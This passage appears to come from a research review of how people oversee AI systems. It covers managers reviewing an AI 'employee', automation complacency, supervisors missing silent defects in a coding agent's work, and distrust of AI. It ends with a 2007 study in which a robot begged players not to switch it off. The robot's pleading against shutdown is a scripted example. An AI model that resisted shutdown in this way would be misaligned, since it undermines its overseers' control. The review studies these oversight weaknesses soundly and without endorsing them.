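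The 18% comes from a May 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article. According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), the article found that managers "identified 18% fewer errors". The share of errors identified is recall, not F1, and in the March draft recall fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. So the 18% is probably the fall in recall from a slightly different version of the analysis, although BCG's summary doesn't include the calculation.

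Many reports give these figures as if they applied to managers in general, which matters much more than a difference of two percentage points. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee" and were 44% more likely to escalate it. This leaves out the condition about organisation charts, as do BCG's summary and Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. A reader would conclude that a study of more than 1,200 managers had found a large general effect, when the drop in errors caught appeared only among about a quarter of the 813 in the experiment. Krass and Human Resources Director both report the condition.

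Some other claims mix up the survey and the experiment. Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI employee group were more worried about AI replacing them, but in the March draft the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, in a summary for BCG's research institute, also present an erosion of "professional identity and trust" as a result of the randomised experiment. In the survey, Wiles and colleagues did find that managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more worried about their jobs and trusted their firm's use of AI less. This correlation could arise because firms that are replacing staff with AI also tend to call it an employee.

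### Proposed remedies

Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms give every agent a human owner explicitly accountable for its work, set minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and design escalation to add to careful checking rather than replace it. They don't tell firms to keep AI off their org charts, but Kropp told Rogelberg that firms that put it there should expect people's behaviour to change and manage that change.

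*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, by giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations while people remain responsible for oversight. A firm could do all of this for a system it calls "invoice software". Fuller and those who oppose calling AI an employee both want these practices, and they disagree mainly about whether the language of employment helps or harms.

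The experiment didn't test any of these remedies, but its results suggest that the simplest version of the first, adding an owner's name to a register, may not change much. ALEX-3 was already the manager's direct report, so in a sense it already had a human owner, yet managers at some firms still gave it a quarter of the blame. Wiles told *Human Resources Director* that the owner should be "the one who's held responsible" when the agent gets something wrong, which implies consequences for the owner. Going by Lerner and Tetlock's review, owners would need to know about those consequences before they start reviewing.

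Minimum review standards don't depend on how responsible anyone feels. A rule that a manager must recalculate three totals in every budget applies equally to a manager who blames ALEX-3 and one who trusts it too much. But managers can follow such a rule mechanically and miss an error in a total they weren't told to check. A firm could also require managers to record what they checked before escalating a document, so that the second reviewer knows where to look.

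One more experiment could test the first remedy. All the managers would review drafts by ALEX-3, and a randomly chosen half would be told beforehand that they must explain any missed errors to the finance director. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in F1 would require nearly 300 managers in each half, all from firms that already have AI on their org charts.

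## Sharing an inspection task with a machine

Every manager in the ALEX-3 experiment reviewed a finished draft, so the results can't show whether people check less carefully when a machine does part of the job. Testing that requires a comparison group of people who do the whole job alone. If people check less when a machine helps, even though nobody has called it a colleague, then some of the apparent leniency towards an AI teammate may occur with any reliable machine.

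### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) compared people working alone with people working after a robot. The 42 student participants looked for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in the same 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurry, and students moved a small square with the mouse to sharpen one part at a time. This let the researchers record how much of each board a student sharpened and how long it took.

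One group inspected the boards alone. The other worked in a team with Panda, an industrial robot arm, and had to find any defects it had missed. Students in the team saw a photo of Panda on the screen and red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. In fact, Panda had only moved a webcam over trays of boards, and the researchers had chosen the marks themselves. The students who worked alone also saw Panda in action, but believed it was inspecting other boards.

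Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the task, then missed 5 of the 24 in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those 5 defects, and students working after Panda found 3.30.

The two groups spent about the same time searching. Both sped up, from about 19 seconds per picture at the start to about 11 at the end, and both uncovered around 90% of each board. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after Panda looked at the defects without taking them in. They compare this with a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. A firm that recorded only how long its inspectors spent on each board would miss this kind of lapse.

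The data cannot show how the gap in detection developed, because Panda missed nothing until the last quarter. The students might have been less attentive from the first board, or might have relaxed gradually as Panda kept getting everything right. The researchers expected effort to fall faster in the team group, but found no reliable sign of this in search time or the area uncovered.

The evidence for the gap is not very strong. The reported p-value of .029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .06, just above the usual .05 threshold. The groups also differed in more than teamwork. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, spread over the whole session, while the others had only five unmarked ones, all near the end. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear (the low-prevalence effect), and that alone could explain the gap.

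The experiment also does not show that adding the robot made inspection worse. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects. If the students in the team group left Panda's marks in place, they and Panda together found about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98%. Because the students paid less attention, the team missed roughly one more defect than it otherwise would have.

### Complacency, automation bias and loafing

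Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have long known that people monitor reliable machines poorly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews two forms of the problem. One, automation complacency, is poor monitoring of an automated system when other tasks compete for attention. For example, a nurse with four patients may stop reading the display on an infusion pump that has never failed.

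Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It can lead to errors of omission, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the software didn't mark, and errors of commission, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

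People can become complacent about a machine without feeling that they are on a team with it, as long as the machine is usually right and, in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, they have something else to do. Social loafing, by contrast, depends on a sense of shared work. The circuit board experiment doesn't fit either definition neatly, because the students had no competing task and a partition separated them from a robot they never spoke to. Cymek and colleagues didn't measure whether the students felt part of a team, but both groups said that they felt responsible for the task and had put in a lot of effort.

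Loafing can occur in addition to complacency. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments in which people monitored a simulated chemical plant, alone or with another person. People checked the automation less when they had a human partner, and in one experiment the two partners together checked no more than one person did alone. Complacency about the automation can't explain this difference, because the conditions differed only in whether people had a partner.

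This matters in hospitals and airports, which often have two people check the same thing. If one radiologist finds 70% of tumours and a second independently finds 70% of the rest, together they find 91%. If the second radiologist relaxes and finds only half of the rest, the total falls to 85%.

Loafing and complacency are hard to tell apart by how people respond to reliability, because both should increase when the other party does good work. In one document-checking study that Cymek describes, people spent less time and missed more errors when the previous reader had been highly reliable, but not when that reader had been less reliable. Students who relax when they follow a reliable robot could be reacting as these readers did to a reliable person.

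But Cymek's own experiment with mammogram-like images produced almost the reverse of the robot result. People who could see an earlier inspector's marks searched for less time than that inspector but detected about as many targets, perhaps because the marks helped them. Still, if the students working with Panda were loafing, they did so differently from people who work after another person.

### An experiment that could separate them

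A better test would vary how much people feel they are on a team with the machine, while keeping the machine and its mistakes the same across groups. Some participants would share a team name and an evaluation with the machine, while others would use it as a tool. The researchers would also vary the machine's reliability and ask participants whether they felt part of a team. The table gives invented figures for the share of the machine's misses that people would catch.

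| Explanation | Tool, 75% reliable | Tool, 95% reliable | Teammate, 75% reliable | Teammate, 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency only | 80% | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Loafing only | 80% | 80% | 72% | 60% |

The important comparison is between tool and teammate at the same reliability, because reliability also affects how rare the misses are. A difference between the 75% and 95% reliable machines could therefore partly be a low-prevalence effect. The misses would need to occur throughout the session, which would also show whether people become less attentive over time.

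*Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020) comes fairly close to testing a shared inspection task. People worked with a human or robot partner, sometimes producing separate output side by side and sometimes contributing to a shared output. Their performance didn't differ between these conditions, although they reported the least effort when they shared output with the robot. But the task was putting cotton balls into gift bags, so nobody had to catch a partner's mistakes.

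The ALEX-3 experiment counted errors caught under different labels, but managers never saw ALEX-3 build up a good record, so they had little opportunity to become complacent.

Other studies suggest that giving an AI a more social role doesn't always encourage loafing. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent whose social prominence varied. Those who began with stronger preferences reported less loafing when the agent was most prominent, while their partners reported no difference. This fits the earlier finding that people loaf less when they value the group, but self-reports don't show whether anyone examined the agent's claims more carefully.

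*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people hold a human more responsible when the human's teammate is an AI. In its first study, 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated the human's responsibility at 47.81 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 40.81 when the teammate was another human. This seems to conflict with the blame that some managers shifted to ALEX-3, but those managers were compared with users of a tool, not with people who had a human teammate. People may blame an AI teammate more than a tool but less than a person. If so, loafing should be weaker with AI teammates than with human ones.

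### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that better AI can make people less attentive and so lead to worse decisions. In his mathematical model, which doesn't involve teams or loyalty, a person can either follow the AI or make the effort to find the right answer. Suppose that being right is worth $100 and that finding the answer takes $20 worth of effort. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right, following it carries an expected loss of $25, so the person does the work and is always right. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right, the expected loss is only $15, so the person follows it. The better AI therefore lowers accuracy from 100% to 85%, even though the person has acted sensibly.

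To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and paid them a bonus for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skill, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Each recruiter had a nearly perfect AI, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was and had practised with it.

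The table covers the last 32 applications, after the practice. Collins (2024) calculated the accuracy figures in *Human-AI collaboration*, and the times are the paper's estimates.

| Help received | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Bad AI | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Good AI | 74.4% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters spent more time with the bad AI than with the good one, as Dell'Acqua predicted. But those with the good AI spent about as long as those with no AI, which fits better with the bad AI making people more attentive than with the good AI making them less attentive. All the groups opened about the same number of sections of each application, so counting what people looked at would have missed a difference in how they worked, as it would have with the circuit boards.

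The evidence that the good AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in accuracy between the good and bad AI could easily be chance (p = .52). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for confidence, the gap was borderline (p = .05 or .06, depending on the analysis). A summary in the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

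Collins points out that recruiters with the good AI would have been right 85% of the time, instead of 74%, if they had always followed it. In Dell'Acqua's model, effort always produces the right answer, but the real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy they gave. The good AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the bad one as having performed "well" and made "some". The words might have affected the recruiters more than the percentages did.

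The paper's figures for how often people followed the AI are also puzzling. Recruiters agreed with the good AI about 74% of the time and with the bad AI about 53% of the time. Given the recruiters' accuracy, these rates imply that for every 100 applications, recruiters with the good AI overturned 8 of its 15 wrong recommendations and 18 of its 85 right ones, while those with the bad AI overturned 24 of its 25 wrong recommendations and 23 of its 75 right ones. It is hard to believe that people who were right 72% of the time on their own caught 24 of 25 errors, so the 53% figure may be too low.

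### Supervising AI agents

AI agents create a similar problem, because they carry out whole tasks and hand over finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks. Nobody presented the agent as a teammate. Its code was correct on two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks on two others. On the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect that passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee the code was correct.

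Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time on those tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

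Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. This gives some support to the argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported "getting rusty" at coding because AI now generated everything. The experiment was far too short to test whether supervising agents causes this loss of skill.

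Seeing an agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one in the same half of the session (40%). Stronger evidence comes from comparing the two halves. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs had done. Practice could also have helped.

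People can also adjust too little to errors they have seen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that failed on one, three or five out of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Going by the failure rates alone, a try was worth 20 cents more with the most reliable version than with the least reliable (45 cents versus 25), but the average bid was only 6 cents higher (27 cents versus 21). Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so some may have doubted their ability to use even a reliable one. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, not how carefully people checked it.

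### How much group identity adds

Group identity is not needed to explain any of the lapses in these experiments. Nobody had introduced the machines as colleagues to Dell'Acqua's recruiters or to the people supervising the coding agent. The students inspecting circuit boards were told they were on a team, but Panda's reliability and the rarity of its misses could explain the whole gap.

That doesn't prove group identity has no effect, and these experiments can't show what percentage of a drop in checking it causes. But the available figures suggest that complacency has a larger effect. Students working after Panda found 66% of the defects it missed, against 85% for those working alone, a gap of 19 percentage points. Calling an AI an employee had almost no average effect on how well managers reviewed documents, and even the disputed effect at firms with AI on their organisation charts was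 a drop of only about 7 points in errors caught. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a firm worried about careless checking should probably address complacency before job titles.

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert fake images of weapons into bag scans, so that screeners see threats more often and get better at detecting real ones. A firm could likewise plant known errors in an AI's drafts, as long as it removes any that reviewers miss.

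People could also inspect the work before they see the machine's marks. When Cymek hid the first inspector's marks from the second, people working in pairs searched for longer and found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms. Inspecting first should reduce both complacency and loafing, but it would use up much of the time the machine was supposed to save.

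## AI as rival: threat, distrust and override

People can grow careless with a reliable AI. Seeing it as a rival gives them a reason to look for its mistakes, but also a reason to reject its correct work. An experiment that counts only the errors they catch will therefore make rivalry look more useful than it is.

### Threats to jobs and to being human

Psychologists who study conflict between human groups distinguish realistic from symbolic threats. A realistic threat endangers a group's jobs, resources or safety, as when an accountant expects software to take over the monthly accounts. A symbolic threat, which some researchers call an identity threat, endangers what makes the group distinctive. A novelist with a secure income may still feel this kind of threat when a program writes a passable short story.

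Both worries are older than chatbots. Ferrari and colleagues describe a study of spontaneous comments from 900 Japanese people who had watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday life. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots' presence would threaten human relations and identity.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested what makes robots threatening. They showed each of 311 Americans one of four short films made to look like a documentary. Each film included an interview with either a Nao, which is clearly a robot, or Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes made to look like its engineer. The robot and narrator claimed in half the films that the new robots could beat humans at tasks such as tennis, weightlifting and chess, and in the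 other half only that the robots could do these tasks.

Participants then rated robots in general. The realistic threat questions covered job losses and safety, and the symbolic threat questions covered human uniqueness. The threat scales run from 1 to 7, and the scale in the last column runs from 1 to 10.

| Robot in the film | Realistic threat | Symbolic threat | Support for robotics research |
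|---|---|---|---|
| Android that beats humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Nao that beats humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Nao, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Both threats were higher for the android that outperformed humans. Superior ability made no reliable difference when the robot was a Nao, and neither did a human appearance when the film didn't compare the robot with people. This fits social identity theory, because a machine that looks human and outperforms humans leaves people's own group neither superior nor distinct. An AI that drafts budgets has no face but writes like a person, so it isn't clear whether reviewers would react to it more as people did to the android or to the Nao.

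In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater threat to human identity. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain these reactions, though realistic threat often explained more.

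A robot that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous than one that can't, and even a person with no group feeling should be warier of it, so these results can't all be attributed to seeing robots as "them". The two experiments also measured only opinions, which don't show how people would oversee a robot. Someone who opposes public money for robotics might check a robot's work line by line or refuse to look at it.

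### Robots as a common outgroup

Self-categorization theory predicts that when machines are salient as a group, people will think of themselves more as humans, and the differences between human groups will therefore seem smaller. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports some support for this prediction from six studies with 3,312 participants.

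In one study, 323 people read either an article about robots taking over more human jobs or one dismissing the idea as a fad. Those who read the first article reported slightly less prejudice against other human groups, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In another study, participants played the treasurer of an imaginary community and divided bonuses among its workers. An equal split would have given each worker $100. On average, Black workers received $4.67 less than white workers when all the workers were human, but the gap was $1.29 when some were robots.

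The largest difference came from a study in which 599 people rated how they would feel about members of other groups as a child's spouse, a boss, a politician, a surgeon or a military commander. People who also rated a humanoid robot for these roles gave the human groups 7.7 more points out of 100 than people who didn't. However, they may not have felt any closer to other humans. A son-in-law of a different religion, for example, might simply look better when compared with a robot.

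The first and fifth studies also have weaknesses. In the first, people who were more anxious about robots were less prejudiced against other humans. But before some of the analyses, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from each of their answers. This corrects for people who give high ratings to everything, but it also makes the correlations between answers more negative. In the fifth study, people who wrote about the robot workforce counted more human groups as being like themselves, but were no less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the task measuring this sense of common humanity may have distracted people and weakened the effect.

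Outside the laboratory, automation often seems to increase tension between human groups. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes how automation increases competition for jobs and strains relations between native-born workers and immigrants. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) summary *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?* notes that prejudice is high in the countries that are automating fastest. According to the summary, people's reactions depend on how they picture automation. If they see jobs slowly disappearing for no obvious reason, they may blame other people, but if they see a robot take a person's place, they may feel solidarity with that person.

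If Jackson and colleagues are right, an AI colleague could make reviewers fairer to the people whose cases they review. The welfare experiments described earlier give little support for this, because reviewers still made partisan errors when an algorithm recommended decisions. But an algorithm that recommends payments is less obviously an outsider than a robot workforce.

Dislike of machines may also differ from ordinary prejudice. In an abstract from EASP's conference programme, Ladak and colleagues propose the term "substratism" for caring less about AIs because they aren't biological. They developed an eight-item scale to measure it in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. People who felt more threatened by AI scored higher, but scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices. This is a reason for caution in applying findings about human outgroups to AI.

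People who scored high on the scale tended to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral decisions, and scores also predicted whether people chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. The abstract doesn't link the scale to checking, rejecting or overriding an AI's work. Any link may be weak, because people can think an AI's interests don't matter and still trust its arithmetic, as they do with a calculator.

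### Trust in human and AI teammates

In the first of two experiments for *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) put students into 247 pairs to plan a fitness app by text chat. One student played the designer and the other the software developer, and each had information that the other needed. In about half the pairs, both students were told that the developer was an AI. A student always played the developer, though, and followed the same rules for clear, unemotional messages in both conditions.

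Designers had less cognitive trust in their developer teammate when they believed it was an AI (3.95 out of 5, against 4.25), and they identified less with their team. Their emotional trust didn't differ reliably, and the pairs performed about equally well. Based on social categorization, the researchers had expected people to trust an AI less partly because it seemed less similar to them. They found no evidence for this explanation, and their analysis pointed instead to doubts about the AI's trustworthiness.

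This is hard to interpret as distrust of machines, because the students who played the AI also trusted their teammate less than those who played a human developer (3.57 against 3.85), although that teammate was a human designer in both cases. Perhaps pretending to be a machine made them feel more distant, or perhaps designers wrote more coldly to a supposed AI. If the conversations were worse, that may also explain some of the designers' lower trust. In the second experiment, with 106 teams of three, having an AI member made no difference to trust through these routes.

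In *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023) at Carnegie Mellon University had people solve chess puzzles and design trusses, the frameworks that hold up bridges and roofs, with an AI teammate. They told some participants that the teammate was another person. People accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. The teammate's skill affected how well the pair did, but whether participants thought it was a person or an AI didn't.

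Chess may be a special case, since people have known for decades that computers play it well. On matters of opinion, people seem to give an AI's answers less weight. Teitelbaum and colleagues, also in EASP, asked Israeli students and British online workers how many people's answers a single ChatGPT response was worth. The median answer was 100 among the students and 30 among the workers. But when the same people saw a response and could revise their own view, they gave ChatGPT much less weight than they gave one anonymous human. That was close to the right amount, because ChatGPT wasn't very accurate on these questions. Low reliance on an AI can therefore be good judgement, even among people who would say they admire it.

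In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both betray. *When Trust Collides* (2025) reports that people playing this game cooperated more and took longer to decide when they believed their partner was human than when they believed it was an AI. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people behave normally when they are only unsure whether an AI is involved. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), calling one member of a group an AI didn't affect how much players cooperated in a game where they saw only the group's total.

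Like the trust games described earlier, these games test expectations of fairness rather than accuracy, so they are weak evidence about how people check an AI's work.

Hiding an AI's identity is one way to remove any effect of group labels, and it seems to be easy. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people identified AI teammates 30.8% of the time and mistook human teammates for AIs 27.6% of the time. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.09, barely better than guessing. But concealment harms oversight, because a reviewer who thinks a person wrote a draft will look for the mistakes that people make. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that people who mistake an AI partner for a human may also perform worse because they use social strategies that suit humans better. Zhang and colleagues advise against such deception, since it didn't improve results.

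### Why one mistake can count for more

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans. Based on six studies with 2,744 participants, Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson propose in EASP that people expect an AI's performance to vary less than a person's, so they treat each result as better evidence of what the AI is like. This is a simpler explanation than prejudice against an outsider, which the avoidance resembles.

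A standard formula for combining old and new evidence shows why this would matter:

weight on a new result = u² ÷ (u² + v²)

Here u is how unsure the reviewer is about the average quality of the work, and v is how much they expect individual pieces to vary around that average. Suppose a manager thinks a colleague's drafts are worth about 90 points out of 100, with an uncertainty of 4, and the next draft is worth 70. If the colleague is human and the manager expects the drafts to vary by 10 points, the weight is 16 ÷ 116, or 0.14, and the estimate falls to about 87. If the colleague is an AI and the manager expects the drafts to vary by only 4 points, the weight is 16 ÷ 32, or 0.5, and the estimate falls to 80. The same bad draft lowers the manager's estimate of the AI more than three times as much, even though the manager isn't hostile to it.

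The formula applies equally to improvements in performance, which helps distinguish this explanation from hostility. People who disliked an AI should be quick to think worse of it and slow to notice that it had improved. Schulman and colleagues instead found that people revised their impressions of AI more than their impressions of humans after identical improvements or declines in performance. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave people the same information about how much the human and the AI varied.

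The belief that a single AI system performs consistently is separate from outgroup homogeneity, which concerns how alike the members of a group seem. The belief could still mislead a reviewer, because some AI systems are erratic. A reviewer who expects consistent work might give up on a useful system after one bad draft or, more dangerously, decide after a few good ones that it no longer needs checking. An employer could reduce both mistakes by showing reviewers how much the quality of the system's past work has varied, as well as its average quality.

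### Whether distrust makes better overseers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether sceptics catch more errors. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to accept it or flag it as wrong. The researchers had written these figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. About a week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation.

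The half of this group with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall than the half with more favourable ones. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for time on the task, so sceptics didn't do better only because they worked more slowly.

But sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and the experiment made that habit look less harmful than it would usually be, because few organisations would keep using an AI that was wrong more often than right. The researchers scored the last seven tables, and the AI's suggestions were wrong in four of them. A worker who flagged everything would have been right 57% of the time, and one who accepted everything only 43%.

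The table shows how much this matters, using invented figures for two reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct figures rejected | Accuracy when 4 in 7 suggestions are wrong | Accuracy when 1 in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 75% | 35% | 71% | 66% |
| Enthusiast | 65% | 25% | 69% | 74% |

These two reviewers have the same sensitivity (1.06), and the sceptic just needs less evidence before objecting. That makes the sceptic slightly more accurate with the bad AI but much less accurate with the better one. Out of 100 suggestions from the better AI, the sceptic catches one more error than the enthusiast and rejects nine more correct figures. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection, which might be true for drug doses but probably not for travel invoices.

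Beck and colleagues' real sceptics may also have had better sensitivity, and repeating the experiment with an AI that was usually right would help to show whether they did. The researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so people who were already good at finding errors in tables may have become sceptical because they had found so many. Making an enthusiast distrust AI wouldn't give them that skill. Workers caught about 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions.

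The experiment also tested whether early mistakes by the AI made people more cautious. The first three suggestions were all wrong for some workers and all correct for others. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the other seven, which seems to conflict with the finding that people revise their opinions of AI quickly. But the workers may not have noticed the early errors, since the description of the task doesn't mention telling them which suggestions were wrong.

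Small changes in the effort needed to override the AI affected how often workers did so, without any change in their attitudes. Workers flagged fewer figures when they had to type in a correction for each one. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

### Professionals with something to lose

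The online workers had no career at stake. A radiologist whose authority rests on reading scans has more reason to resent a program that reads them too. In a 2022 survey of medical students and doctors, Ekaterina Jussupow, Kai Spohrer and Armin Heinzl found that people who felt AI threatened their professional identity were more resistant to it. Resistance to a technology could range from complaining about it to ignoring a correct diagnosis.

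Doctors sometimes give correct advice too little weight. In a 2023 experiment with professional radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't consistently improve diagnoses, partly because the radiologists underweighted the AI's information compared with their own. They also didn't account for the overlap between the two sets of information. Ordinary overconfidence could explain the first mistake, and the second has no obvious connection to pride. Distrust helped the dermatologists mentioned earlier, like the emissions workers, only when the AI was wrong.

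Professionals can also have sensible reasons for keeping their distance from an AI, such as protecting their reputation. Conway, in EASP, asked 402 people about a scientist who handed parts of a research project to either a PhD student or a language model. They considered using the model less moral, expected worse results from it, and were less willing to trust the scientist to oversee future projects. Each difference was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. A scientist who knows this might reject good work from an AI, or hide having used it, without feeling threatened by the AI.

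Blame is another factor. Meyers and colleagues, in the same programme, summarise seven studies with 1,838 participants on machines with a "manual mode" that lets a person take over. When an AI made a mistake in driving, surgery, radiology or investing, people blamed the human more if the human could have taken control. The difference was again about 0.8 standard deviations. In the checking model, an override button therefore raises s, the reviewer's share of the blame for a missed error. The button might also lead to needless overrides, depending on how harshly people judge a doctor who overrules an AI that turns out to be right.

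A hospital that found its radiologists rejecting too much correct AI advice would need to know why. Reassurance about jobs might help those who felt threatened, but it would do little for those who feared being sued or overrated their own reading of the scan.

### Testing an AI that might replace its reviewer

None of the experiments above measured how many errors reviewers catch when told that the AI they are checking might take their job. The students in Fraune's price-guessing game played against robots but had no work to check.

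A direct test would give every group of reviewers the same AI output, with planted errors, and vary only how the AI was introduced. One group would read that the AI was there to assist them, another that the firm was considering replacing them with it, and a third only that an AI had produced the work. A fourth group could read that the AI showed a kind of judgement once thought uniquely human, which would separate symbolic threat from realistic threat. Within each group, half would receive output that was mostly right and half output that was often wrong. If threatened reviewers caught more errors without rejecting more correct work, that would suggest vigilance rather than hostility.

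Financial incentives complicate this test. Someone who expects to lose their job if the AI does well gains from every error they report, real or not. The manager in the checking model expects 2% of drafts to contain a $1,000 error, and so skips a $30 check that is worth only $20. If each error found is also worth $1,000 to the manager in job security, a check is worth $40, and the manager reads the draft. The firm benefits from this extra checking, but the manager gains just as much from a false alarm if the boss believes it, and a false alarm is easier to produce.

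A second reviewer who doesn't know what the first has at stake could check each reported error. If the manager got credit only for confirmed errors and lost some for false alarms, a manager who saw the AI as a rival would still have a reason to look hard for errors but much less reason to invent them. The firm would need enough people who could judge the work independently, and they would have to come from staff who might also expect the AI to replace them.

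## Willingness to switch off, retire or risk a machine

Reviewers who want to be rid of an AI may report errors that don't exist, while reviewers who are fond of one could be reluctant to shut it down if they ever need to. Stopping a system is the strongest form of oversight, because it ends all of the system's work, good and bad. A manager can override ALEX-3's sales forecast and still work with ALEX-3 the next day, but shutting the system down means losing it.

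### Robots that ask to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had 49 people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with an iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The iCat suggested which colours to try, giving some players clever suggestions and others poor ones. It either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

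After eight minutes, the experimenter told the player over a walkie-talkie to switch the iCat robot off with a dial. The written instructions had warned that this would erase its memory and personality forever. The robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the player turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Every player switched it off. The table shows the average time this took for the 38 people whose sessions went to plan.

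| Robot's suggestions | Insistent robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

The robot's cleverness and politeness both had a statistically significant effect on the delay, but each average comes from only 8 or 11 people. Turning the dial took less than two seconds, so nearly all of the delay came before people began turning it. Bartneck and colleagues think people hesitated because the robot seemed alive, but some may only have been waiting for a polite robot to finish speaking. Because the iCat begged in every condition, the experiment can't show how much the begging mattered.

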